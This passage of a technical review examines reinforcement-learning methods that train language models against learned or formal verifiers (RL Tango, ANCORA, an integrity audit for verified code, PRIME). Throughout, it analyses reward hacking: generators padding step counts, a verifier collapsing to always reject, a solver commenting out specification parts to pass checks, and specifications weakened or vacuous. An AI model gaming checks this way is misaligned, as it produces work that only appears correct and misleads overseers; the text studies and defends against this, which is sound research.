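The published formulas also affect the length of solutions. RL Tango divides each step's reward by *K* so that the generator has no incentive to write more or fewer steps, but normalising across the group brings an incentive back. Suppose a two-step solution and a ten-step solution both reach the right answer, and the verifier accepts every step. The step rewards are 0.5 and 0.1, with a mean of about 0.17. Every step of the longer solution is below the mean, so the update makes that solution less likely. If both solutions are wrong and the verifier rejects every step, the longer solution's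 steps are above the mean instead. A generator could then improve its relative score on problems it cannot solve by splitting its work into more steps.

### The verifier's reward

The verifier earns its reward mainly for a final verdict that agrees with the answer key. If the generator's answer matches the key, the verdict should be "Correct", and otherwise it should be "Incorrect". The rest of the reward is for format:

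```
verifier reward = (1 if the final verdict agrees with the key, else 0)
                  + 0.8 × format score
```

The format score starts at 1 and drops for each fault, such as a missing explanation for a step or a mismatch between the number of verdicts and the number of steps. A well-formatted assessment therefore earns 1.8 if its final verdict is right and 0.8 if it is wrong.

Early in training, this reward pushed the verifier towards always answering "Incorrect", because most of the generator's solutions were wrong. If 90% of solutions are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is right 90% of the time. GRPO cannot easily correct this behaviour once it is established, because all five assessments of a solution then reach the same verdict and earn the same reward for correctness. Comparing them can only train the verifier's formatting.

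Tango counters this by multiplying the verifier's advantages by a weight that depends on whether the solution was actually right. Each weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions in its class, with a moving average to smooth out changes between batches. If 10% of solutions are right, each right solution gets three times the weight of each wrong one:

```
weight of a right solution / weight of a wrong solution = √(90 / 10) = 3
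```

Wrong solutions still have more total influence, but their advantage falls from 9:1 to 3:1. *RL Tango* reports that without this reweighting, the verifier quickly collapsed and its step verdicts became poor guidance for the generator.

Neither part of the reward depends on whether the step verdicts are right. The researchers expect the step verdicts to improve anyway, because the verifier writes them before its final verdict. If checking the steps carefully tends to produce the right final verdict, GRPO will make careful checking more likely.

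### Results on mathematics and other reasoning

In the main experiments, the generator is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the verifier is Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family. The researchers chose this verifier because it can read longer inputs. It is weaker at mathematics than the generator, so the setup does not depend on a stronger verifier.

Both models train on 455,000 questions with known answers. The comparison run starts from the same fine-tuned generator and uses plain GRPO with only the answer key. Each model answers each problem once, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

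| Benchmark | Fine-tuned only (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO with Tango (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 27.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.1 | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| **Mathematics average** | 25.8 | 37.0 | 46.1 |
| BoardgameQA (logic) | 46.6 | 55.3 | 60.5 |
| CRUXEval (code) | 44.3 | 48.8 | 51.4 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 85.9 | 88.1 | 90.0 |
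| TableBench (tables) | 34.4 | 38.2 | 42.3 |
| **Out-of-domain average** | 52.8 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Tango beat plain GRPO on all nine benchmarks, including the four that do not resemble the training problems. The most striking result is the doubled score on AIME 2025, but it is one of the least certain because the competition has only 30 problems. The generator went from solving three to solving six. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the 10-point gain.

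The average gives each benchmark equal weight, regardless of size. About 70% of the 9.1-point gain comes from AIME and AMC, which together have only 100 problems. The MATH-500 result is more reliable, because Tango solved 34 more of the 500 problems than plain GRPO, a gain of 6.8 points with a standard error of about 2.6.

The researchers repeated the comparison with two other algorithms, which mainly differ from GRPO in how they calculate advantages. The mathematics average rose from 37.2% to 46.7% with RLOO and from 37.1% to 46.9% with REINFORCE++. Because the gains are so similar, luck in a single training run is unlikely to explain them, although all the runs share the same starting model and test problems.

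The revised version of *RL Tango* adds an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both generator and verifier and reports substantial gains, so the benefit extends beyond Qwen models.

### What explains the improvement

Compared with plain GRPO, Tango adds a second model, rewards for individual steps, and much more computation, as well as training the verifier. The main comparison shows that together, these changes help, but a fixed verifier that scored steps well might have produced some or all of the gain.

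The improvement more likely came from the extra information that step rewards gave the generator about where its solutions went wrong than from less reward hacking. The plain GRPO baseline had little hacking to remove, because its reward comes from an answer key, and Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers of this kind rarely accept a wrong answer.

A comparison with PRIME, which updates a scoring model during training, comes closer to isolating the effect of the kind of verifier because PRIME used the same base model and training data. In the researchers' own reproduction, PRIME averaged 44.8% on the five mathematics benchmarks. Tango averaged 46.1% after 200 generator updates and 49.5% in a longer run of 300. Since PRIME also trains its verifier, these results help compare ways of training a verifier but don't show whether training one is necessary.

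The plain GRPO baseline was not especially strong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the Qwen team's fine-tuned version of the same base model, averaged 42.9% on the same benchmarks, 5.9 points above plain GRPO and 3.2 points below Tango at 200 updates. The 300-update Tango run had the best average among the models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with complete results, but it did not lead on every benchmark. On MATH-500, for example, it scored 82.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 83.6%.

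*RL Tango* also reports that Tango needed 60 generator updates to match the accuracy that plain GRPO reached after 200, and calls this a 3.3-fold gain in training efficiency. But Tango also needed 20 verifier updates and the 40 warm-up updates, for a total of 120, and its verifier had to write a step-by-step assessment of every solution that the generator trained on. The saving in computation must therefore be smaller than 3.3-fold, and there may be none.

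Tango shows that richer feedback can add a lot even when the answer key is already accurate, which bears on the claim that the verifier limits progress. To show that the verifier was the best use of the extra resources, the researchers would also have needed to test plain GRPO with the same amount of computation or with a larger generator.

### How good the step verdicts are

The researchers tested the trained verifier on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which human annotators have marked the earliest error, if there is one. The benchmark combines the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones, using an F1 score:

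```
F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed) × (accuracy on sound)
     / (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on sound)
```

A verifier that accepts everything scores zero, because its accuracy on flawed solutions is zero. In the table, GSM8K contains school-level problems, MATH contains standard competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain olympiad-level problems.

| Verifier | Average F1 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
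|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tango's verifier (7B) | 43.9 | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 45.5 | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 52.7 | 74.9 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 41.0 |

Tango's verifier had the best average among the models of similar size that the researchers tested. On the two harder sets, it also beat Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times as large. This is impressive for a verifier trained without step labels. It is less clear how much training with the generator contributed, because the comparison includes the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B but not the verifier's base model.

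The verifier still makes many mistakes. An F1 score of about 44 could mean, for example, that it recognises 80% of sound solutions but locates the error in only 30% of flawed ones. With any combination that gives this score, the generator would often receive the wrong step rewards.

A printed example in *RL Tango* shows how a verifier can earn full reward for its final verdict with faulty reasoning. The problem asks for how many integers *n* this expression is a real number, with logarithms to base 10:

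```
√[ (log(n²) − (log n)²) / (log n − 3) ]
```

If x = log n, the fraction under the root is x(2 − x)/(x − 3). It is zero when x = 0, non-negative when 2 ≤ x < 3, and negative or undefined for every other positive integer *n*. The solutions are therefore *n* = 1 and the 900 integers from 100 to 999, or 901 in total.

The generator's 17-step solution gives 1000. The verifier accepts the first ten steps, rejects the last seven and concludes that the solution is incorrect. That final verdict agrees with the answer key. The first ten step verdicts are also right, and the verifier correctly explains the sign errors in steps 14 and 15. Other parts of its assessment are weaker:

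| Step | What the generator wrote | The verifier's reason for rejecting it | Problem with that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Splits the range of log n at 1, 2 and 3 | An integer *n* cannot lie between 0 and 1 | The interval is for log n, not *n*, and the extra split at 1 does no harm |
| 12 | The fraction is positive when log n is between 0 and 1 | An integer *n* cannot be less than 1 | The step is wrong, but because the fraction is negative there |
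| 13 | The fraction is negative when log n is between 1 and 2 | The step should say that the fraction is negative | The step already reaches that conclusion, though by muddled reasoning |
| 17 | Counts 1 + 999 integers | The right count is 899, and *n* = 1 does not belong | The right count is 901, and *n* = 1 does belong |

The verifier's count of 899 was wrong, but it correctly rejected the solution because the generator's count of 1000 was different. By the same reasoning, the verifier would have rejected a solution with the right answer, 901. Training would eventually penalise that mistake, but in this example training reinforces the whole assessment, including the faulty explanations.

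Suppose again that all solutions in the group have 17 steps, the verifier rejects half of all steps, and the wrong answer has an outcome advantage of −1. With α at 0.1, the generator gets a combined advantage of −0.6 for the first step of this solution. The largest penalty, −1.6, falls on step 11, where the verifier's objection is mistaken. Step 12, which contains the first clear error, gets −1.5. The verifier puts most of the penalty on roughly the right part of the solution, so even imperfect step verdicts can be more useful than one score for the whole answer. But its verdict on step 11 could still count as a miss on ProcessBench.

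The answer key cannot determine such details because it gives the verifier only one bit of information about each solution. For a wrong 17-step solution, the right final verdict is consistent with any of the 131,071 patterns of step verdicts that include at least one "Incorrect". When a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training on the key can even lead the verifier to overlook the mistake, since only a final verdict of "Correct" earns the reward.

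One example cannot show how often any of this happens. The math training data has no step labels, so the researchers could not measure how often the step verdicts were correct when the final verdict was correct.

### The last-letter experiment

The researchers used a simpler task to measure the verifier's step accuracy during training. The generator receives a list of words and joins their last letters, adding one letter per step. A program can work out the right letter for each step, so it can check the verifier's step verdicts as well as the final one. The verifier still learns only from the final result.

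In one of the paper's examples, the generator gives "d" as the last letter of "overflown". The verifier corrects the letter to "n" and rejects the step. It accepts the next step, where the new letter is right, although the string still contains the earlier mistake.

Both models start from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers first fine-tuned them for several dozen steps on lists of two to four words, mainly to teach them the format. Reinforcement learning then used lists of up to 10 words, and the tests used lists of up to 12. They compared Tango with plain GRPO, a version in which only the verifier learned, and a control in which the verifier was frozen and only the generator learned.

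When both models were trained, the generator reached the highest accuracy of any run, and the verifier's F1 scores rose steadily for both steps and final verdicts. The rise in step scores is the most direct evidence that rewards for final verdicts can improve step verdicts. When the generator was frozen, the verifier improved at first, then quickly levelled off. The researchers conclude that the verifier needs new and more varied solutions to keep learning.

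With the verifier frozen, the generator made no progress for the first 20 updates because the step rewards were inaccurate. It started to improve as α fell and the outcome reward, which came from an accurate answer key, gained more weight. It still finished behind the plain GRPO baseline, which used no verifier, so a poor fixed verifier was worse than none.

This control supports only the claim that training the verifier is better than freezing a weak one. The frozen verifier had been prepared only on short lists, so it may never have been good enough to guide a generator on longer ones. A more informative control would freeze the final verifier from a Tango run and train a new generator against it. If that generator did as well as Tango's, the benefit would come from having a good verifier, and the two models would not need to learn together.

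The last-letter task also makes it unusually easy to learn step verdicts from final ones. The final string is right only if every letter in it is right, so a right answer means that essentially all the steps were sound. In mathematics, a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right number. The steady rise in step accuracy may therefore not carry over fully to harder problems, and the ProcessBench scores suggest that the verifier still needs to improve a great deal.

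### Whether Tango resists reward hacking

*RL Tango* describes fixed verifiers as susceptible to reward hacking and its own verifier as more robust. It attributes this robustness mainly to randomly sampling the verifier's written verdicts. Sampling can help only if it lowers the average reward for responses that exploit the verifier. The researchers do not compare sampled verdicts with deterministic ones from the same verifier, so their results do not show whether sampling helps.

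Tango's strongest protection is probably the answer key. Suppose solution C in the worked example contained a phrase that made the verifier accept all four of its steps. The solution's step advantage would rise to zero, because each step would earn the group's average reward. Its combined advantage would be 0.9 × (−1.41), or about −1.27. Fooling the verifier would reduce the penalty from about −1.5, but the update would still make the solution much less likely.

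This protection disappears when every answer in a group is wrong, because all the outcome advantages are then zero and a solution that fools the verifier gets a positive advantage over those that do not. Hard problems produce many such groups, and they are also where a generator can gain the most from fooling the verifier. On long solutions, summing over steps can give the verifier more influence than the answer key even in mixed groups, as the 17-step calculation showed.

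The decay of α limits both risks. By the end of training, the step rewards have a hundredth of their initial weight, and the researchers say they reduce it partly to prevent reward hacking. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the claim of robustness harder to assess. If a run ends without hacking, the reason might be that the verifier is robust, that the answer key prevented hacking, or that the verifier no longer has much influence. Keeping α at 0.1 throughout would have tested the verifier better.

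*RL Tango* does not measure reward hacking directly. It reports no hacking rate and does not track the gap between the verifier's step rewards and a true reward during training. Benchmark accuracy kept improving, so the generator did not stop solving problems altogether, which would be the most severe kind of failure. But the benchmarks check only final answers, so they could miss subtler problems, such as vague steps that the verifier tends to accept.

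The closest thing to a measurement of reward hacking is the verifier's step accuracy in the last-letter task. If the generator had learned to get wrong steps accepted, the verifier's F1 score on those steps should have fallen. It rose in the Tango run, which is mildly encouraging, but it changed only slightly in the frozen-verifier run, where hacking should have been easiest. The frozen verifier seems to have done harm because it was inaccurate from the start, and there is no sign that the generator learned to exploit it. If so, Tango's verifier had little hacking to resist in this experiment.

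A direct test would be to save the generator at regular intervals and have people or much stronger models label the steps in its solutions. Researchers could then calculate how many newly accepted steps were wrong, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with rubric criteria, and compare the results for a learning verifier and a frozen one of similar initial accuracy. The test would be most informative on problems where the generator rarely finds the right answer, because the verifier matters most there.

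It would also show how much of Tango's stability depends on the answer key. Many tasks have no key, and without one the generator loses its outcome reward and the verifier loses its training labels. *CoVerRL*, by Pan, Yan and colleagues, studies this harder case with a single model that alternates between generating and verifying.

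## ANCORA: a learned problem-setter and a fixed formal verifier

ANCORA's verifier, the Verus compiler for Rust programs, is not trained, but what it checks changes because a single 3-billion-parameter model writes both the specifications and the programs. The model is the proposer when it writes a specification and the solver when it writes a program, and it learns from Verus's results in both roles.

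Unlike Tango's learned verifier, Verus has no weaknesses from training for the solver to exploit. But a model that sets its own problems can set worthless ones, which Verus cannot detect.

### Specification, implementation and proof

A verified program has three parts. The example here is a function that looks for a number x in a list and returns its position i, counting from 0, or the length of the list if x is not there. It is adapted from *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

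| Part | Content | Who writes it in ANCORA |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | (a) i is between 0 and the length of the list. (b) If i is less than the length, the item at position i is x. (c) No item before position i is x. | Proposer |
| Implementation | Start at position 0 and move right until reaching x or the end of the list. | Solver |
| Proof | Throughout the loop, i is between 0 and the length, and no item before position i is x. | Solver |

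Verus often cannot infer facts like those in the last row by itself, so the solver has to state them. Verus then checks that they hold and that the specification follows from them. If it accepts, the program meets the specification for every possible list. Verus can still reject a correct program, for example when the proof leaves out a necessary fact.

Suppose the proposer leaves out condition (c). The other two conditions still look reasonable, but a program can satisfy them by always returning the length of the list, which means that x is missing, without checking any items. Condition (a) holds and condition (b) does not apply, so Verus correctly certifies the program.

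A specification that demands little or nothing is vacuous. Its preconditions, which are the assumptions it makes about the input, can also make it vacuous. For example, every program meets a specification that covers only lists that are both empty and non-empty, because no such list exists. Verus is right to accept a program that meets a vacuous specification, but if the true reward is for useful code, the accepted program is a false positive.

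### One iteration

Each training step has six stages:

1. ANCORA chooses eight seeds, which are existing specifications, from a pool.
2. The proposer writes eight candidate specifications from each seed. The prompt asks for one meaningful change, either a small extension or a simpler subproblem, and forbids changes that only rename things.
3. A filter checks each candidate's format, compiles it without a function body to check its syntax, and uses simple heuristics to reject vacuous postconditions (the conditions on the program's result).
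4. The solver makes eight attempts at each specification that passes the filter, and Verus accepts or rejects each one.
5. The algorithm calculates advantages for both roles and updates the model.
6. A new specification joins the pool if Verus accepted at least one attempt and the specification is not too similar to one already there.

A step can therefore produce 64 specifications and 512 attempted solutions. Over the first 1,500 steps of the main run, between 55% and 88% of candidates passed the filter. The pool grew from 436 to 1,258 specifications, so fewer than 1% of the candidates entered it.

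To choose seeds, ANCORA balances those that have led to good proposals against those it has rarely tried. In the simplified form that Yang analyses, with the listed example setting of 2.5, each seed's priority is

```
average past reward + 2.5 × √(log(total visits) / visits to this seed)
```

With 1,000 total visits, the second term is about 2.1 for a seed with 10 visits and 1.0 for a seed with 40. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the less-visited seed would be chosen even if its past proposals had all received zero reward. The actual program adds several adjustments, including gradually discounting old visits.

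The solver's reward is 1 if Verus accepts its program and 0 otherwise. The proposer's reward is 1 if Verus accepted exactly one of the eight attempts at its specification and 0 otherwise. Both roles use the version of GRPO that divides by the group's mean reward.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of +7 and each failure gets −1. With the usual division by the standard deviation, the success would get about +2.6. When four of the eight succeed, both versions give each success +1 and each failure −1.

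Dividing by the mean approximates training on the logarithm of the success rate instead of the rate itself. On that scale, an improvement from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. Yang chose this version because other researchers had found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves without expanding the set of problems it can solve when given many attempts.

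The proposer's group is the set of eight specifications from one seed. Yang's text and pseudocode are inconsistent about whether this group includes candidates that the filter rejected. Suppose the filter rejects two of the eight and one of the remaining six earns the reward. If the rejected candidates count as zeros, the rewarded specification gets +7 and the other seven get −1 each, so the update directly discourages malformed specifications. If they do not count, the rewarded specification gets +5, the other five get −1 each, and the malformed specifications have no effect on the update.

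Solver responses are much longer than the proposer's specifications, so they would otherwise dominate the shared model's updates. ANCORA rescales the two roles to have equal total weight per token, then multiplies the proposer's share by 0.375.

### Rewarding problems solved exactly once

Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt at a specification succeeds. For exactly one attempt in eight to succeed, one must succeed and seven must fail, and the success can be any of the eight. The proposer's chance of a reward is therefore

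```
P(reward) = 8 × p × (1 − p)^7
```

The slope of this function is 8(1 − *p*)⁶(1 − 8*p*), which is positive when *p* is below 1/8 and negative above it. The chance of a reward is therefore greatest at *p* = 1/8, where it equals (7/8)⁷, or about 0.39.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1% | 5% | 12.5% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the proposer gets a reward | 7% | 28% | 39% | 20% | 3% | almost 0 |

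The proposer's expected reward is highest for problems that the solver can only just solve. When the solver's success rate on a type of problem rises from 12.5% to 50%, the expected reward for proposing it falls by more than 90%, which pushes the proposer towards harder problems. The reward is also noisy, since even a specification of ideal difficulty gets no reward 61% of the time.

This reward gives some protection against vacuous specifications. An obviously vacuous one is easy to satisfy, so most attempts succeed and the proposer gets no reward. A specification with a well-hidden loophole is more dangerous. If the solver finds the worthless solution once in eight attempts, the proposer gets its full reward, the worthless solution gets the maximum advantage of +7, and the specification can enter the pool. The reward for that loophole should fade as the solver learns to use it, but the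 proposer could get more reward by finding others.

Yang also tried two smoother rewards. One, 4p(1 − p), is highest when half the attempts succeed, and the other favours specifications with very low success rates. In a comparison with one run each, the once-in-eight reward reached 62.2% on the main benchmark, 4p(1 − p) levelled off near 58%, and the reward favouring very low success rates reached 54% before collapsing to 17.3%. This ranking is not reliable, because in later runs with other settings each reward was stable in some runs and collapsed in others, and 4p(1 − p) sometimes did best.

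### Why valid outputs can disappear

Before fine-tuning, the base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, solved only 0.4% of the benchmark problems in one attempt. Yang found that reinforcement learning from this starting point fails, with the model producing fewer and fewer valid outputs.

Yang explains this with an example in which one output in 256 is valid. A group of eight then contains a valid output only 3.1% of the time:

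```
1 − (255/256)^8 ≈ 0.031
```

In the other 97% of groups, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. In most of the remaining groups, one valid output gets +7 and seven invalid ones get −1. The update penalizes those seven outputs but not the other 248 invalid ones. If the update covered all 256 outputs, each invalid output would get a weight of 1/256, but in a group of eight, each sampled one gets 1/8, or 32 times as much. Valid and invalid programs are similar in many ways, so these concentrated penalties can make valid outputs less likely too.

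The optimiser's momentum can make this worse. A misleading update keeps moving the parameters for about ten more steps, even when the following groups contain no signal. Valid outputs then become rarer, which leaves more groups without a signal. Yang presents this as a plausible mechanism, not a proof that collapse must happen.

ANCORA fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning to avoid this starting point. The first examples cover 68 basic specifications, with reasoning and solutions from two larger models, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Training on these examples mainly teaches the format and raises the score only to about 0.5%. ANCORA then runs short periods of reinforcement learning, keeps the outputs that Verus accepts, removes near-duplicates and fine-tunes the model on what is left. Repeating this raises the score to 26.6%. If every problem had that success rate, about 92% of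 groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success.

Collapse can still happen later. In two test runs that chose seeds by recent average reward, the share of valid specifications began to fall after 300 and 420 steps, respectively, and dropped below 10% in both. The proposer had started writing program bodies or leaving out postconditions. In a third run, which ranked seeds by best past reward instead, 77% of specifications were still valid after about 530 steps. However, its proposals had become much less varied, so a high rate of valid specifications does not guarantee a useful supply of new problems.

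### Results and the comparison with PSV

The main benchmark, Dafny2Verus, contains 274 problems that earlier researchers translated into Verus from Dafny, another verification language. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested its self-play method, PSV, with the same base model and benchmarks, so PSV is the natural comparison.

Like ANCORA, PSV has a proposer, a solver and Verus as a fixed verifier, but it does not train the proposer. It shows the proposer 12 existing problems, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how often the current solver succeeds, and asks for a new problem at a chosen level. The solver makes ten attempts at each problem. PSV then fine-tunes the original model on accepted solutions, keeping at most one per problem, and repeats the process. It never penalises rejected programs, because Verus can reject correct ones. ANCORA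 gives its solver a negative advantage for a rejected program if another attempt in the group succeeds.

The table shows how often a single attempt succeeds. "Own specifications" means the benchmark's specifications were also the seeds for training. "Transfer" means the seeds came from Dafny2Verus.

| Benchmark | Seeds | Fine-tuned start (%) | PSV (%) | ANCORA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | Own specifications | 26.6 | 65.6 | 81.5 |
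| MBPP (78 problems) | Own specifications | 8.8 | 36.8 | 44.1 |
| HumanEval (85 functions) | Own specifications | 6.2 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| MBPP | Transfer | 8.8 | 25.3 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval | Transfer | 6.2 | 16.2 | 17.2 |

ANCORA's best-known result, the rise from 26.6% to 81.5%, is therefore a score on specifications that the model practised on during training. Such practice is a legitimate use of a formal verifier, since a developer with a fixed list of specifications might want exactly that. The transfer scores, which measure performance on new problems instead, are much lower, at 36.2% and 17.2%.

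The prompt format also affects the comparison, because PSV's prompt includes one worked example and ANCORA's has none. When Yang tested ANCORA in PSV's format, it scored 74.3% on Dafny2Verus, and its lead fell from 15.8 points to 8.7.

PSV closed the rest of the gap when Wilf and colleagues increased the number of generated problems from 4,000 to 32,000 per iteration. Its score rose from 59.5% to 74.3%, the same as ANCORA's in that format. The larger PSV runs also reached 44.3% on MBPP and 26.3% on HumanEval, compared with ANCORA's 44.1% and 19.2% in its own format. ANCORA's proposer also worked at a large scale, with up to 128,000 candidate specifications over 2,000 steps. It is therefore unclear how much a trained proposer adds over a prompted one that writes enough problems.

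ANCORA's advantage also shrinks when each model gets ten attempts. On MBPP with its own specifications, ANCORA's score rises only from 44.1% to 47.9%, while standard PSV's rises from 36.8% to 53.7%. ANCORA became very consistent on the problems it could solve, but it could solve fewer problems than standard PSV. This is disappointing because Yang chose the update rule partly to avoid narrowing the model's range.

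In further tests by Wilf and colleagues, filtering out bad solutions with Verus mattered more to PSV than either of two methods for improving the problems. When they trained the solver on every program it wrote, including those Verus would have rejected, the Dafny2Verus score fell from 65.6% to 31.8%. Removing the difficulty labels instead lowered the score to 60.2%, and using a fixed set of examples in the proposer's prompt lowered it to 55.0%.

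### Freezing one role at a time

Yang ran two controls in which only one role learned. With proposer updates turned off, the control scored 36.9% at step 99, close to the full system's 38.6%, but it levelled off by about step 300 and finished 25.3 points behind. Both systems used the same verifier, so the gain came from training the proposer. This weighs against the claim that the verifier always limits progress.

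With solver updates turned off, the proposed problems became trivial or impossible, and by step 400 the model solved fewer benchmark problems than it had after fine-tuning. This decline shows that learning to propose can damage the ability to solve when both roles share parameters. Shared parameters also make the frozen-proposer run harder to interpret, because solver updates could have changed how the model wrote specifications. A cleaner control would use a separate, frozen copy of the model as the proposer.

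Versions of the ANCORA paper also conflict on whether the model's own problems helped as seeds. An earlier version described a main run in which half the seed choices could pick newly admitted problems, and a run using only the original seeds, which reached 51.3% by step 400 and then fell to 12% by step 800. In the current version, Yang states that the reported run took its seeds only from the original, curated specifications. If so, the growing pool supplied no seeds in the run that produced the main result, and cannot have kept that run's training stable by doing so.

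### How far the evidence reaches

ANCORA's main results and controls come from single training runs. Wilf and colleagues ran PSV five times and reported an uncertainty of 1.7 points on Dafny2Verus, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap. Such variation could easily explain ANCORA's one-point lead in the HumanEval transfer test, where PSV's reported uncertainty was 1.3 points.

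All the experiments with a proposer use the same 3-billion-parameter model and one verification language, Verus, and progress levelled off within the 2,000 steps. Yang also trained the solver alone on mathematics problems with a Python tool, which raised its MATH-500 score from 22.6% to 56.8% in 300 steps. This suggests that the solver's update works outside Verus, but it does not show whether the proposer would.

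Yang has also withdrawn the earlier version's claim that ANCORA built its curriculum from no human solutions. The current version replaces it with a caveat about where the data came from. The initial seeds derive from public Verus and Dafny examples, and the few solutions needed for the first fine-tuning came from two language models that had been trained on human-written code.

Other researchers cannot yet repeat the training. As of June 2026, Yang's public release contained the two seed pools and the program that runs Verus, but not the training code or the trained models.

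### Putting an audit above the verifier

A model can cheat a checking system even if the formal verifier it uses is sound. In an experiment that trained only the solver, on a mixture of mathematics and Verus tasks, Yang found that the model could pass a text check by commenting out part of the specification. The compiler ignores comments, so the program no longer had to satisfy that part. Yang replaced the check with one that restores the required specification before compiling. In the rerun, performance on Verus tasks still improved.

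Ma and colleagues make this kind of protection central to their system, published in October 2026. They train models to write verified programs and identify three ways the models can cheat: weakening what the program must guarantee, narrowing the inputs it must handle, and telling the verifier to assume something the program should prove. The verifier can accept the program in each case, so they added an integrity audit that can overrule the verifier.

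The audit has two parts. A specification check extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly. A proof check looks for unproved assumptions and for instructions that exclude code from verification. The reward then combines the audit with partial credit:

```
score = share of proof obligations met
        − 1 if the specification changed
        − 3 if the proof check fails
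        + 2 if the program verifies and passes the audit
```

Proof obligations are the separate facts that the verifier must establish, and the share proved is a weighted average over categories. Suppose a task has only two categories, postconditions with weight 1 and checks for safe list access with weight 0.5. If the verifier proves two of a program's three postconditions and all its safety checks, the share is (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.78. Ma and colleagues fix the number of obligations before the model starts, so the model cannot raise its share by adding trivial ones.

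| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies and passes the audit | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies only with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

With this reward, a model with 35 billion parameters went from solving 66.1% to 93.5% of held-out code-writing tasks on DafnyBench, a set of Dafny programs. Training with a reward of 1 for a soundly verified program and 0 for anything else reached only 71.0%. Both results after training may be slightly high because the researchers used the held-out tasks to choose each run's best checkpoint. The simpler reward also required sound verification, so the comparison shows the value of partial credit rather than of the audit. Partial credit may help so much because it still gives a signal when every attempt in a group fails.

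ANCORA could use the same audit to stop its solver from changing a specification, but not to stop its proposer from writing a bad one. Ma and colleagues start with a specification that the model must return unchanged, but a newly proposed specification has no original to compare it with.

One solution that Yang prints from late in training shows how a specification can become longer without becoming harder. The function takes a list of number pairs, finds the pair with the smallest second number, and returns that pair's first number, which must exceed a threshold. The proof states that the first number in every pair is above the threshold. Since the program never changes the list, Verus could normally accept this only if the specification already assumed it about the input. In that case, the threshold adds no work for the program. The proof also states that each second number is less than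 or equal to itself, which is true of any number.

This problem still has some value because it requires a real search. One example cannot show how common such padding is, so someone would need to read a sample of the admitted specifications to find out. In a related setting, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, used language models to translate coding tasks and their tests into the formal language Lean, which then checked proofs that the task and tests conflicted. They reviewed 60 of these machine-checked proofs by hand and judged 52 faithful to the original task and tests.

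## PRIME and Cooper: updating a scoring model during training

Few tasks have a formal verifier like Verus, so most training relies on less dependable ones. Tango trains its verifier by reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute because the verifier writes several assessments of a solution for each update. PRIME and Cooper use a simpler verifier, a scoring model that outputs numbers. It learns by supervised learning, in which each update moves its scores towards known labels.

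### Step rewards from a log-probability ratio

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, which gives every token its own reward even though its labels cover only whole answers. The idea comes from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. It needs two language models: a fixed reference model, and a scoring model that learns from the labels. The score of an answer *y* is

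```
r(y) = β × log( P_score(y) / P_ref(y) )
```

where P_score and P_ref are the probabilities that the two models would write *y*, and β is a constant, 0.05 in PRIME. The score is positive if the scoring model is more likely than the reference model to write the answer.

PRIME trains the scoring model by converting each score r into a predicted probability that the answer is correct, σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r)). The loss is −log σ(r) for a correct answer and −log(1 − σ(r)) for an incorrect one. Reducing this loss makes the scoring model more likely to generate correct answers and less likely to generate incorrect ones.

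A language model's probability of writing an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

```
r(y) = sum over tokens t of  β × log( P_score(token t | earlier tokens)
                                      / P_ref(token t | earlier tokens) )
```

Each term is the reward for one token, and adding up the terms within a step gives a step reward.

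These terms are more than an arbitrary way to divide up the score. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after *t* tokens, q_t, depends on the scores of all the ways the answer could continue:

```
q_t = β × log( average of e^(r(y)/β) over the reference model's endings )
```

By definition, e^(r(y)/β) is the ratio P_score(y) / P_ref(y). This equals the ratio for the tokens so far times the ratio for the ending. Averaging the ratio for the ending over the reference model's endings gives the sum of P_ref × (P_score / P_ref), which is the sum of P_score over all endings, or 1. Only the ratio for the tokens so far remains, and β times its logarithm is the running total. The running total is therefore β times the logarithm of the average of e^(r(y)/β) over the reference model's endings, and a token's reward is the change in this value when the token is added.

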